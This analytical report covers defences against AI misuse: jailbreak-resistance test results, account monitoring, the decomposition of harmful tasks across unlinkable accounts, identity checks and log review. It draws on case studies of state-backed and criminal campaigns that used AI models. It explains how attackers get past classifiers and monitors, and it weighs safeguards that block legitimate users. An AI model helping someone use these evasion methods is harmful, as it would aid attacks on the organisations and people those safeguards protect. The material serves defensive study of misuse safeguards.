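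A little arithmetic shows the force of repeated attempts. If each attempt has the same small chance *q* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. This approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *q* is. Testers of Anthropic's final system found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of finding one after about 137,000 queries. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer.

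The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, and they drew out forbidden information almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. The expert time its testers needed to break a system rose about 40-fold, but that figure comes from a single pair of models and covers only biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says that one model took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

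Davies attributes the progress to the money and effort companies have directed at particular risks. Smarter models have not been much safer by themselves. In a public competition the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders improved, and he thinks the field is "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

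Academic defences have done worse. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their methods to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. With ample computing power, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

### How far the premises hold

A safeguard is largely fixed when an attacker arrives with a secret jailbreak, since the provider cannot repair a weakness it does not know about. But the safeguard may already cover methods its developers never saw, as the 95% result for unfamiliar techniques suggests. The attacker also has difficulty adapting, because a customer can tell that the system refused an answer but usually not which layer was responsible or how close the score came to the threshold.

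Probes may also make it less useful for attackers to rehearse privately. OpenAI trains its probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. An attacker who practises on an open-weight model can build probes for that model, but they will not respond exactly as the provider's do. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces an attacker's chance of succeeding on the first live attempt.

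**The attacker can try repeatedly.** Participants in a bounty programme can trigger the classifiers again and again. On a commercial service, repeated flags may get an account banned, and the attacker then needs another. Testers sent about 114 queries an hour to Anthropic's final system, a pace that an attacker trying to avoid attention could hardly keep up from one account. A real attacker therefore gets a limited number of attempts, though a group with money can buy more.

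Whether one success is enough for an attacker depends on what the attacker finds. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with problems at many steps.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple model. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If the steps are independent and all require such an answer, the chance of completing *N* steps is 0.6 to the power *N*. This is about 0.6% for ten steps, and about 22% for an expert group that needs help with only three. The researchers stress that the model is an illustration. Its assumption that all steps are equally difficult is doubtful, because in their own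 test over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question but only four contained one to the hardest.

A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the attacker can reuse it at every step. The claim that one success is enough is therefore nearly true for universal jailbreaks, but much weaker for narrow ones unless the attacker needs very few answers. In cybersecurity, a narrow jailbreak can be dangerous by itself if it yields a working exploit. OpenAI prioritizes widely reusable jailbreaks in this field but also tracks narrow failures that would enable an important step in a severe attack.

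Even a successful jailbreak may make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by giving GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, to Claude Opus 4 with and without jailbreaks. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with another. The lowest score is not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four options.

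The errors that a jailbreak introduces into a model's answers hamper novices most, because a specialist may notice them and ask again. But this protection is unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks preserved nearly all of the accuracy of an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues found that their two jailbreaks damaged answers to different degrees, which they take as a warning that attackers could probably find others that do less damage. A safeguard offers more protection if the only jailbreaks that get past it ruin the answers, but the developer has to test for this rather than assume it.

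**The need to serve ordinary users limits how strict a safeguard can be.** In early 2025 this limit looked severe, because the version that held up for thousands of hours refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic's final system of January 2026 would have refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic, where its decisions did not affect users. Much of the improvement may have come before the exchange classifier, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older pair of classifiers refused only 0.073%. At least for chemical and biological weapons, classifiers can now be strong without blocking many ordinary users.

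An average over all traffic can still hide the burden on particular groups. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards on biology questions. The safeguards blocked 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should block, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests they blocked also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Biologists may therefore be refused far more often than the typical user.

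Blocking misuse without blocking legitimate work is harder in cybersecurity because it has so many legitimate uses. In tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computers against attack.

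A better rule can ease this conflict. According to NeuralTrust, Anthropic now lets Opus 5 users look for flaws in source code, which developers routinely do with their own programs, but still blocks them from looking for flaws in compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers. *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the model's system card, notes that classifiers intervened in 5% of one benchmark, down from 42%, with little change in measures of robustness. The new rule probably explains part of that drop. It also gives up some protection, since attackers can read open-source code too.

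### What "robust" can mean

OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model built with deep learning, the technique behind all current language models. It says it aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find them. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. By the companies' own accounts, then, a robust safeguard is one that takes a lot of work to defeat.

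The tests allow a rough estimate of what it would cost to find a serious weakness. Suppose skilled red-teamers charge $100 an hour. The person who found the serious weakness in Anthropic's final system spent 30 hours on it, which comes to $3,000. All the testers together spent 1,736 hours, or about $174,000. An attacker who knows whom to hire might pay close to the lower figure, while one who has to try many people might pay the higher one or more. Clymer and colleagues' novice, with less than $30,000, could afford only the lower figure. A well-funded group could afford either, and a state could do so easily.

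Even $174,000 did not buy a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, so a group that needs one should expect to pay more. But the bounty hunters were probably less skilled than the people such a group would employ, judging by the experts who broke the two-stage version. The price is only for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People with the same skills may be able to find a jailbreak for another kind of harm in minutes.

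Safe makers use a comparable measure, the number of minutes a safe withstands a skilled person with tools. But a burglar has to break into each safe separately, whereas an attacker who has paid for a universal jailbreak can use it from any account, and can share or sell it, until the provider discovers and fixes the weakness. If a safeguard costs $174,000 to defeat, the first attacker pays that amount, but later ones may pay almost nothing.

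## Watching accounts and limiting access

An attacker with a universal jailbreak still has to send each request through an account that the provider can watch. The provider can add up weak evidence from many exchanges until it is sure enough to ban the user. It can also decide who gets access to a dangerous capability.

### Greenblatt's proposal

In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, Greenblatt asks how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse if its models stayed about as easy to jailbreak as 2023 models. His main example is a small group of people who want to make a biological weapon but lack the expertise. He expects them to need at least hundreds of answers, so the company could miss most of their requests and still catch one, which is enough to ban the user and report them to the authorities.

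The company removes virology and related subjects from the training data of its ordinary model. Customers who need biology apply for a separate service, whose model was further trained on the removed material. They identify themselves, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price, which discourages casual use and covers the cost of monitoring them.

Several detectors then check the exchanges. Some check only the request or only the answer, and others check a randomly reworded version, which makes it harder to find one input that gets past them all. Human experts read the exchanges with the highest suspicion scores. If they find evidence of bioterrorism, the company bans the user permanently and refers the case to the FBI. It also bans anyone who tries to jailbreak the service, even if the attempt fails.

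Suppose the detectors flag each harmful request with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that they flag at least one of *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The same formula favoured the attacker in the last section, where one success in many attempts was enough to break a safeguard. Here it favours the defender, who needs to detect only one of the attacker's many requests to expose them. Greenblatt uses *p* = 5% and *n* = 100. The table also shows the detection rates needed to reach the same final result with fewer requests.

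| Harmful requests needed | Attackers caught if *p* = 5% | *p* needed to catch 99.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

A detector can easily reach 5% if it may flag as many harmless requests as it likes, so the figure means little without a false positive rate. Greenblatt sets this rate at 0.1%, treating it as the share of requests the company can have people read. If the biology service handles a million requests a day, people would have to read 1,000 of them. At five minutes each, that would occupy ten or eleven full-time reviewers.

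The reviewers are essential because innocent users who send many requests are also likely to be flagged. A biologist who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged. If every flag led to a ban, the service would soon lose most of its heavy users.

Reviewers can also make mistakes. An attacker who sends ten requests a day would have one flagged every two days on average, among about 2,000 harmless ones. If reviewers recognise only half of the attacker's flagged requests, the effective *p* falls to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the attacker within 100 requests falls from 99.4% to 92%. Reviewers also need to read the requests in time, because an attacker who sends all 100 in an afternoon may finish before a reviewer opens the first flagged one. Greenblatt suggests suspending users who have many requests waiting for review.

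He proposes testing the whole arrangement with a red team that includes experts in both biology and language models who know the general design. The company should launch the service only if the team would have a very high probability of being caught when making about 50 varied bioterrorism requests. With *p* = 5% and perfect reviewers, the chance of catching the team would be 92%.

### Where the arithmetic can fail

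A 99.4% chance of catching each attacker is less reassuring if there are many attackers. With 200 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.994²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

Greenblatt raises this objection himself and replies that a company would not have to stand by while 200 people tried. It could adopt a rule that once the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempted weapons projects on its service, the company must either close the service or make detection much more reliable. If attackers come one after another, the chance that one of the first four succeeds is a little over 2%.

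The rule works less well if many attackers start at about the same time, perhaps because a jailbreak has just become public. Some may finish before the company opens its first investigations. The rule also counts only the attackers the company has caught. If a method completely evades the detectors, its users trigger no investigations and the company has no reason to tighten anything.

That possibility also undermines the formula, which assumes that each request gives the detectors an independent 5% chance of catching the attacker. Suppose one attacker in ten has a reliable way past the detectors and the formula holds for the other nine. The overall catch rate would then fall from 99.4% to about 89%, and it could not exceed 90% no matter how many requests the project took. Among 200 attackers, about 20 would get through because of the jailbreak alone.

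An average detection rate can hide an even worse result. A detector that flags half of the requests from one attacker in ten, and none from the others, has an average rate of 5% but catches only about 10% of attackers. A provider therefore needs to know how its detection rate varies between attackers, particularly for the most skilled. A test with a fixed set of harmful requests may not reveal this. Using several different red teams, as Greenblatt recommends, would partly address the problem.

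Greenblatt hopes that reliable attack methods will be rare because a banned attacker cannot keep experimenting. He considers immediately refusing the most suspicious 2% of requests while people read only the top 0.2%. But an attacker who is refused learns that the attempt failed and can try again, so the company loses some of the advantage of banning. Flagging requests silently reveals less to the attacker, who may then receive a harmful answer before anyone intervenes.

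Attackers can also spread their requests over several accounts. At *p* = 5%, the detectors flag one harmful request in 20 on average, so an attacker would lose about five accounts over a project of 100 requests. Those accounts are easy to replace if opening one takes only an email address. If it takes a passport, the attacker needs several accomplices or false identities, and every ban gives the police a lead. Much of the proposal's strength therefore comes from the identity check.

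Greenblatt thinks cybercrime should be treated differently from biological weapons, where a single completed project may be a catastrophe. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so unless AI becomes far better than they are, it adds to the danger mainly by making their work cheaper. The damage then grows with the number of criminal requests, and a provider can let some through as long as the total stays low.

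In other ways cybercrime is harder to control. Programmers need the same knowledge as hackers, so a company cannot easily move it from its main model to a separate service. The company may be unable to demand a passport from every customer, and people could read perhaps one request in 10,000 because there is so much traffic. As a fallback, Greenblatt suggests estimating the number of criminal requests and the damage they cause, then introducing identity checks if the damage passes a threshold. Some harm would occur before the checks began. The policy also depends on AI being mainly cheap labour, which is harder to believe now that Mythos Preview has turned one paragraph of instructions into working exploits.

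### Detectors that remember earlier requests

The formula is useful only if the detectors flag harmful requests more often than harmless ones. Suppose an attacker divides a project into requests that each look like ordinary work, and the detectors flag them at the same 0.1% rate as everyone else's. The chance of flagging at least one of 100 requests is then 9.5%, the same as for an innocent biologist, and a reviewer will find nothing wrong with the flagged request. To catch this attacker, the provider has to consider the requests together.

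*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that keep a record for each user. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector that read one request at a time scored 0.60 on divided tasks, and 0.76 after training on examples of them.

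The first detector was given only a user's latest requests, so it lost old evidence as new requests came in. The next version kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history, which could be 400 requests long, and a language model read them together and judged the user. With a large model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a much smaller one it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be capable enough to recognize how the requests fit together. False positives still rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic.

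This record follows a user through one stable account, so an attacker with many accounts can leave too little evidence in each to be detected. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for that case. It gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with requests of similar meaning from any account. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the evidence from several accounts and decides whether it belongs to one attack. Very few requests reach this last stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

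The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that reads each conversation separately. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
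| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85% | 4.30% |

Looking across accounts clearly helps, but even the lowest refusal rate here is almost 15 times Greenblatt's review budget. The comparison is rough because his budget is for single requests and these rates are for whole conversations. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. A large provider probably also has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

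Six red-teamers attacked successive versions of this monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. They used 1,159 user identities and made more than 100,000 attacks. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing a jailbreak try variants of it from one account after another. This is good evidence that the monitor works against attackers who experiment on the live service, but much weaker evidence that it works against a group that has rehearsed in private and arrives with a finished method, since there may be no earlier variants for the monitor to find.

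Recognising an attack is also easier than recognising it in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In each harmful transcript, they marked where the agent first committed to something harmful and where it accomplished the attacker's goal. A monitor got credit only if its first flag fell between these two points. For divided tasks, the median window was ten messages long.

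The best type of monitor did very well on divided tasks by the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.95, but every monitor was poor at placing its first flag inside the window. Flagging too late cannot prevent the harm, and although an early flag may stop the attacker, a human reviewer would see only innocent-looking messages and may well clear the account. Pramod and colleagues also let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which is far more than any company could have people read.

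The hardest case is an attacker whose accounts the provider cannot connect. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector that links requests by meaning alone, without account data. One part of the detector learns to group requests that serve the same harmful purpose, and another keeps it from grouping harmless requests that only share a topic. In a test on a very large collection of requests, it detected more than 76% of harmful projects with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

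Four months later, a second paper with the same first author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reached a much gloomier conclusion. The researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks in which every part was something an honest user might want. They also assembled 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the same parts. To count as usable, a defence could block no more than 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

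None of the defences tested could reliably stop the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task new to the defences, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time and always by the second. TwinGate blocked nothing at the setting that met both limits. Its earlier success probably depended on harmful requests differing somewhat in meaning from the harmless ones around them, and the second test removed that difference.

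Better analysis of requests cannot always reveal that one attacker is behind several accounts. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one ordinary piece of software. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the answers. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so it cannot use them to distinguish the two.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues work out what this costs an ideal defender, one that knows exactly what each request provides and sees every request in order. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from honest ones, the lowest success rate the defender can force on its least protected task is

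1 − *B*/*D*.

*B* is the number of harmless requests the defender is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every task. The defender can stop a task by denying any one part, so it denies the part that the fewest honest users want. *D* is the total of those users' requests over all the tasks. In this collection, *D* is 1,998, or 17.5% of the harmless requests. A defender willing to block at most 1% of them, about 114, can therefore reduce the attacker's success only to about 94%.

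The defender does better if the provider can recognise its regular customers. When honest requests came from stable, familiar groups and the attacker's from new ones, an ideal defender could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests. But this advantage weakened when the attacker could try again after a refusal. Under the same conditions, attacks succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen. Simulated attackers who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked a request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who never changed their approach. This supports Greenblatt's concern about immediate refusals.

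The tasks are synthetic, built so that no single part would look suspicious, and nobody knows how many real attacks can be divided this way. If even one necessary step is one that honest users rarely request, *D* is small and the provider can block that step with little effect on honest users. Still, the work identifies what a provider needs when its detectors don't have enough evidence: a reliable way to link accounts to people, a way to make each new identity hard to obtain, or some control over what users can do with the answers.

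### Checking users before the first request

Identity checks and restricted access can supply the first two of these, and they work without advance warning of an attack. A provider can take weeks to examine an application and give no dangerous help in the meantime, so an attacker gains nothing from a new jailbreak or a very short project until the provider lets them in.

Checks also make the defences inside the service more effective. If they keep out all but 20 of the 200 attackers in the earlier example, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 70% to about 11%. This is optimistic, because the attackers who pass will probably be better resourced and likelier to have a reliable jailbreak. A ban also becomes a serious loss, rather than a brief inconvenience, if each person can hold only one account.

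OpenAI uses this kind of restriction for cybersecurity. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is for security researchers who need abilities that ordinary accounts lack. Individual applicants have to pass a check of a government identity document and further "know-your-customer" checks like those at banks. OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as whether the applicant's device is secure, and uses all this information to decide how much cyber capability the person or organisation may have.

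OpenAI relied on the Trusted Access programme when it introduced GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own evaluation. UNN's *OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra* reports that corporate clients in the programme would get access first. The rollout began on 3 September 2026 with some cybersecurity customers, and other paying customers were to follow. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that people on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would get no access.

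The programme checks who a person is and whether their work is legitimate, whereas a paid plan shows only that somebody can pay. Requiring payment makes large numbers of accounts more expensive, but it is no obstacle for a funded group. For ordinary paying customers, protection against cyber misuse therefore comes mostly from Astra's refusals and classifiers.

Anthropic was stricter at first with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners and open-source developers. With its later model, Claude Fable 5, it limits what the model will do more than who can use it. Classifiers block requests for working exploits, whoever makes them. This avoids having to judge thousands of applicants, but it blocks requests from professional testers as well as criminals.

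These restrictions make work harder for legitimate users. Members of OpenAI's programme must provide identity documents and, since September, have also needed a physical security key. This may be a small nuisance for an employee of a large security firm, but it is a greater burden for an independent researcher who works under a pseudonym or whose government issues documents that the checks do not accept. People who can't or won't comply keep the standard model, which may refuse parts of their work.

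Limiting access also delays defenders, while attackers can strike in the meantime and some can use other models. A small software project or a hospital may need help finding its own weaknesses as urgently as a large corporation does, but may take longer to qualify or never apply. Giving early access to open-source developers, as Anthropic did, eases this problem because many organisations depend on the code they maintain. But each group a provider adds also increases the number of accounts that could be misused.

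Greenblatt's scheme also reduces privacy, because it requires people to read some customers' requests. He thinks companies should tell users that what they ask a powerful model is not private, and he compares it to email sent to a contractor. Many businesses would find this hard to accept for unpublished research or details of their own security flaws. Some might prefer a competitor that checks less, which gives providers a commercial reason to keep their checks light.

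### When a trusted account becomes a threat

A provider can check someone's identity when an account is opened, but somebody else may be using it later. A thief who takes over a trusted account gets its privileges and its history of legitimate security work, which may make new requests for exploits look normal. For an attacker who needs only a few answers, stealing an account could be easier than finding a jailbreak.

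Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, to make this kind of theft harder. Because the secret credential stays on the device, a thief cannot get it by tricking the owner into typing a password on a fake website, and would have great difficulty copying it. Members who do not set this up return to standard access, Biometric Update reports.

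A passkey protects the login, but it does much less against an intruder who already controls the owner's computer and can use a session the owner has opened. OpenAI's device security checks may catch some of these cases. The risk is probably greater with organisations than with individuals, because an intruder may need to compromise only one of many employees to reach the organisation's AI tools.

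An account owner who turns hostile is harder to stop, because every check on them was accurate. The person may have joined with honest intentions and changed their mind, or a state may have placed them in a real security firm years ago. Identification still deters people who fear prosecution, though not a state's own agents.

Once such a person has trusted access, the provider has to depend on monitoring again, under conditions that favour the attacker. The provider has deliberately weakened its first defence, the filters, to allow these users requests that would otherwise be blocked. Honest members also ask for exploits every day, so the hostile member's requests are surrounded by harmless requests for the same things. Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that detectors failed in this situation.

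A restricted service is easier to monitor because it has fewer users. Reviewers who could read 0.1% of a million requests a day could read 5% of 20,000, so the detectors can flag much weaker signs of trouble. If this raised *p* from 5% to 30%, the chance of catching someone within ten requests would rise from 40% to 97%, though a single harmful request would still go unflagged 70% of the time. Reviewers could also ask a member for proof of permission to test a particular system, which would be impractical with the general public.

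Limiting what each trusted account can do would reduce the damage further. A company that tests the security of banks might get help only with the systems named in its contracts, so a thief or a hostile employee could not easily turn the model against a power station. OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction. In November 2026 it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra built to keep vulnerability research "in scope" (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*). In security testing, the scope is the set of systems that the tester has permission to attack. Such a limit works only as well as the provider can confirm that permission, and a jailbreak may remove it if the model enforces it through training alone.

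## What logs and after-the-fact review add

Often a provider can catch a hostile user with trusted access only by examining what that person did over days or weeks, which requires a record. After-the-fact review means examining stored exchanges after the user has received the answers. It cannot take an answer back, so its value against a sudden attack depends on what else it can achieve.

### What providers store and who reads it

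By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of what customers do through its API, the interface that lets other software use its models. According to a November 2026 version of its developer documentation, these logs may contain prompts, responses, and data derived from them, such as classifier scores. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

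Anthropic has chosen the same period for its most capable models. Some business customers had been using Claude under "zero data retention", meaning the provider does not store an exchange after processing it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that this option would no longer be available from 9 June 2026 for Mythos-class models, which include Claude Fable 5. The company's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. The rule also applies to customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so an attacker cannot avoid it by choosing a different cloud service.

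Software does most of the review of stored conversations. By default, no Anthropic employee can open one. If an automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a member of a small approved group may read it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

A thirty-day retention period is shorter than some attacks. If a user spreads 100 harmful requests evenly over ten weeks, the provider never has more than about 43 of them on file at once. Both companies can keep suspicious material for longer, but this helps only with users they already suspect. If a jailbreak is discovered six weeks after an unsuspected user relied on it, the provider has probably deleted the evidence.

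### What a later check can do that a live filter cannot

A live classifier has to keep up with all traffic while users wait, but a later check can take minutes and use the strongest model available. If such a check costs two cents per exchange, a service with ten million exchanges a day would spend $200,000 daily to check everything, but only $2,000 to check the most suspicious 1%. The provider can also make this check very sensitive, because a false alarm wastes some computing time but does not interrupt a customer's work.

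Later review can also use information about what happened after a request. A question about how a company's network is laid out is routine for an administrator, but it looks more suspicious if the same user asks an hour later for help sorting hundreds of other people's passwords. The live filter had to classify the first question before the second one arrived. Similarly, two accounts may seem unrelated until both appear in the records of one break-in.

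Third, a provider can search stored exchanges for a method that nobody recognised at the time, which even a good filter cannot do without those records. When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, the provider can look for earlier uses of it and find people whom every detector missed. It can also search the records when a victim reports an attack and supplies the time, the target or a piece of the attacker's software.

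*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes an automated attack that was hard to stop in any single exchange but raised many flags while it was being developed. The Institute therefore recommended monitoring across batches of requests. A group that prepares on its own computers, or on another company's poorly monitored service, raises no such flags with the target provider, whose log begins with the finished attack.

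### Four benefits of review

Review can stop an attack that is still under way, prevent others like it, identify the attacker and deter people who fear being identified. An attack without warning affects each benefit differently.

Review can stop an attack only if it leaves enough time to act, and slow, careful review uses up some of that time. It therefore suits long projects and campaigns with many victims, and is nearly useless against an attack that follows within minutes of one answer from the AI.

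Preventing repetition does not require the provider to be in time for the first victim. Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that produces a working break-in and plans to use it against 20 companies, one each week. If review exposes the method after the first attack, and the provider closes the gap before the second, 19 companies escape. In general, exposure after the first of *N* attacks prevents

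*N* − 1

of them. That is 95% of the harm if *N* is 20, half if *N* is 2 and none if *N* is 1. The timing matters as well as the number. If the provider needs five weeks, five companies suffer and 15 escape, and if the attacker strikes all 20 on the same night, review saves nobody. It therefore offers much more protection against a criminal who lives off repeated thefts than against someone who plans to release a pathogen once.

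The example also assumes that the attacker keeps using the same method. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if so, change the software until it passed. Defenders used to gain time by exposing an attacker's tools, because people had to build new ones. This group had automated much of that work, so each exposure probably protected later victims for less time.

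A provider can identify attackers precisely. In another case from the same report, Anthropic investigated Chinese-speaking operators who had targeted about fifty organisations. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province and learned that one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. A provider can give such details to the police or to other companies, but they are useful only if someone can act on them. The measures Anthropic describes in this case are bans and additional monitoring.

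### When the risk of being identified deters

Let *p* be the chance that review identifies the attacker, *L* the penalty that follows and *G* the gain the attacker expects. A person who weighs these up will be deterred only if

*p* × *L* > *G*.

If a criminal expects to make $200,000 and would regard a prison sentence as equivalent to losing $2 million, the chance of being identified must exceed 10% to deter the crime. Deterrence depends on the criminal's own estimate of that chance, so even excellent monitoring does not deter someone who has not heard of it. The estimate may also fall with time, because an attacker whose victims notice nothing for a month can hope that the provider has deleted the relevant records by then.

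Deterrence fails for attackers who expect to die, because no later punishment matters to them. For these attackers, *L* is close to zero however good the logs are. *L* is also small for attackers whom a state protects. The provider may name them and publish the evidence, but they can avoid prison by staying in their home country. Publicity may embarrass the state or force it to replace its agents, but that is a much weaker penalty than prison.

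An attacker with a stolen identity might face a severe sentence, but *p* is low, and the investigation may lead first to an innocent person. Attackers already use stolen identities often enough to make logs less useful. Many programs connect to an AI service with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the provider records the activity under the name of the key's owner. Anthropic's 2026 report notes that a thief can sell such a key, use computing at someone else's expense, and hide behind the owner's identity. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and the activist's requests were mixed in with those of the real owners.

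If the criminal in the example uses such a key and the chance of being identified falls from 15% to 2%, the expected penalty drops from $300,000 to $40,000, far below the expected gain. Deterrence therefore works best against people who use their own names and have something to lose. They probably include many novices, but few members of funded groups or intelligence services.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

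The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the clearest public case of review stopping a capable attacker mid-operation. The state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, banned accounts, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities.

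The safeguards on single exchanges had failed. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the work into tasks that each looked acceptable in isolation. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. A group that wanted only three answers would not have been exposed this way.

Although ten days is fast for an investigation, the attack moved faster. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and in another it took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database. An account that stayed active for all ten days could in principle have done both about two dozen times. Part of the delay may be unavoidable, because banning the first account at once warns the attackers before the provider has found their other accounts. However, the attackers can continue while the provider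 waits. Anthropic's report does not include the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it had happened by mid-September.

A ban also doesn't necessarily end an attack. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to the victims' networks to other teams, who could continue without Claude. Only the victims could shut them out, so notifying them was at least as important as the bans. Investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data in the case, a kind of review that is more thorough than live filtering but too slow to run in real time.

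The disclosure did little to prevent imitation. Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection, but it reported in September 2026 that the group's methods had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Publicly available software now reproduces much of the group's setup. Closing one group's accounts keeps that group from carrying on as before, but others can still use its methods.

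### What the misuse reports of 2026 show

In several of the 2026 cases, the attacks were very fast and detection was slow. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one breach, they went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes days could not have prevented either theft.

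Faster review could have limited the harm in the same case. The attackers stole an API key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain whose systems they compromised. If the owner or the provider had noticed the theft on the first day, it would have been too late to protect the first victim, but the attackers would have needed another key to continue. They might have had one, since they stole keys from several victims.

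Review leads to action against many accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which its automated safeguards and investigators had found. The September report also covers six other kinds of harm, including biological misuse. The news outlet WDBO, describing the report, says Anthropic blocked research that "could have led to biological weapons". That wording doesn't specify what the users intended, which is often hard to establish when a provider intervenes early.

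All these cases involve attackers who were caught. The 832 bans might cover nine-tenths of the serious offenders or one in twenty, and the total does not show which. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its September report because they were notable and novel, so they are not representative even of the misuse it knows about. Attackers who sent thousands of requests or left their own servers exposed are probably easier to catch than careful ones. Someone who got three useful answers through a stolen account and then stopped may not appear in any report.

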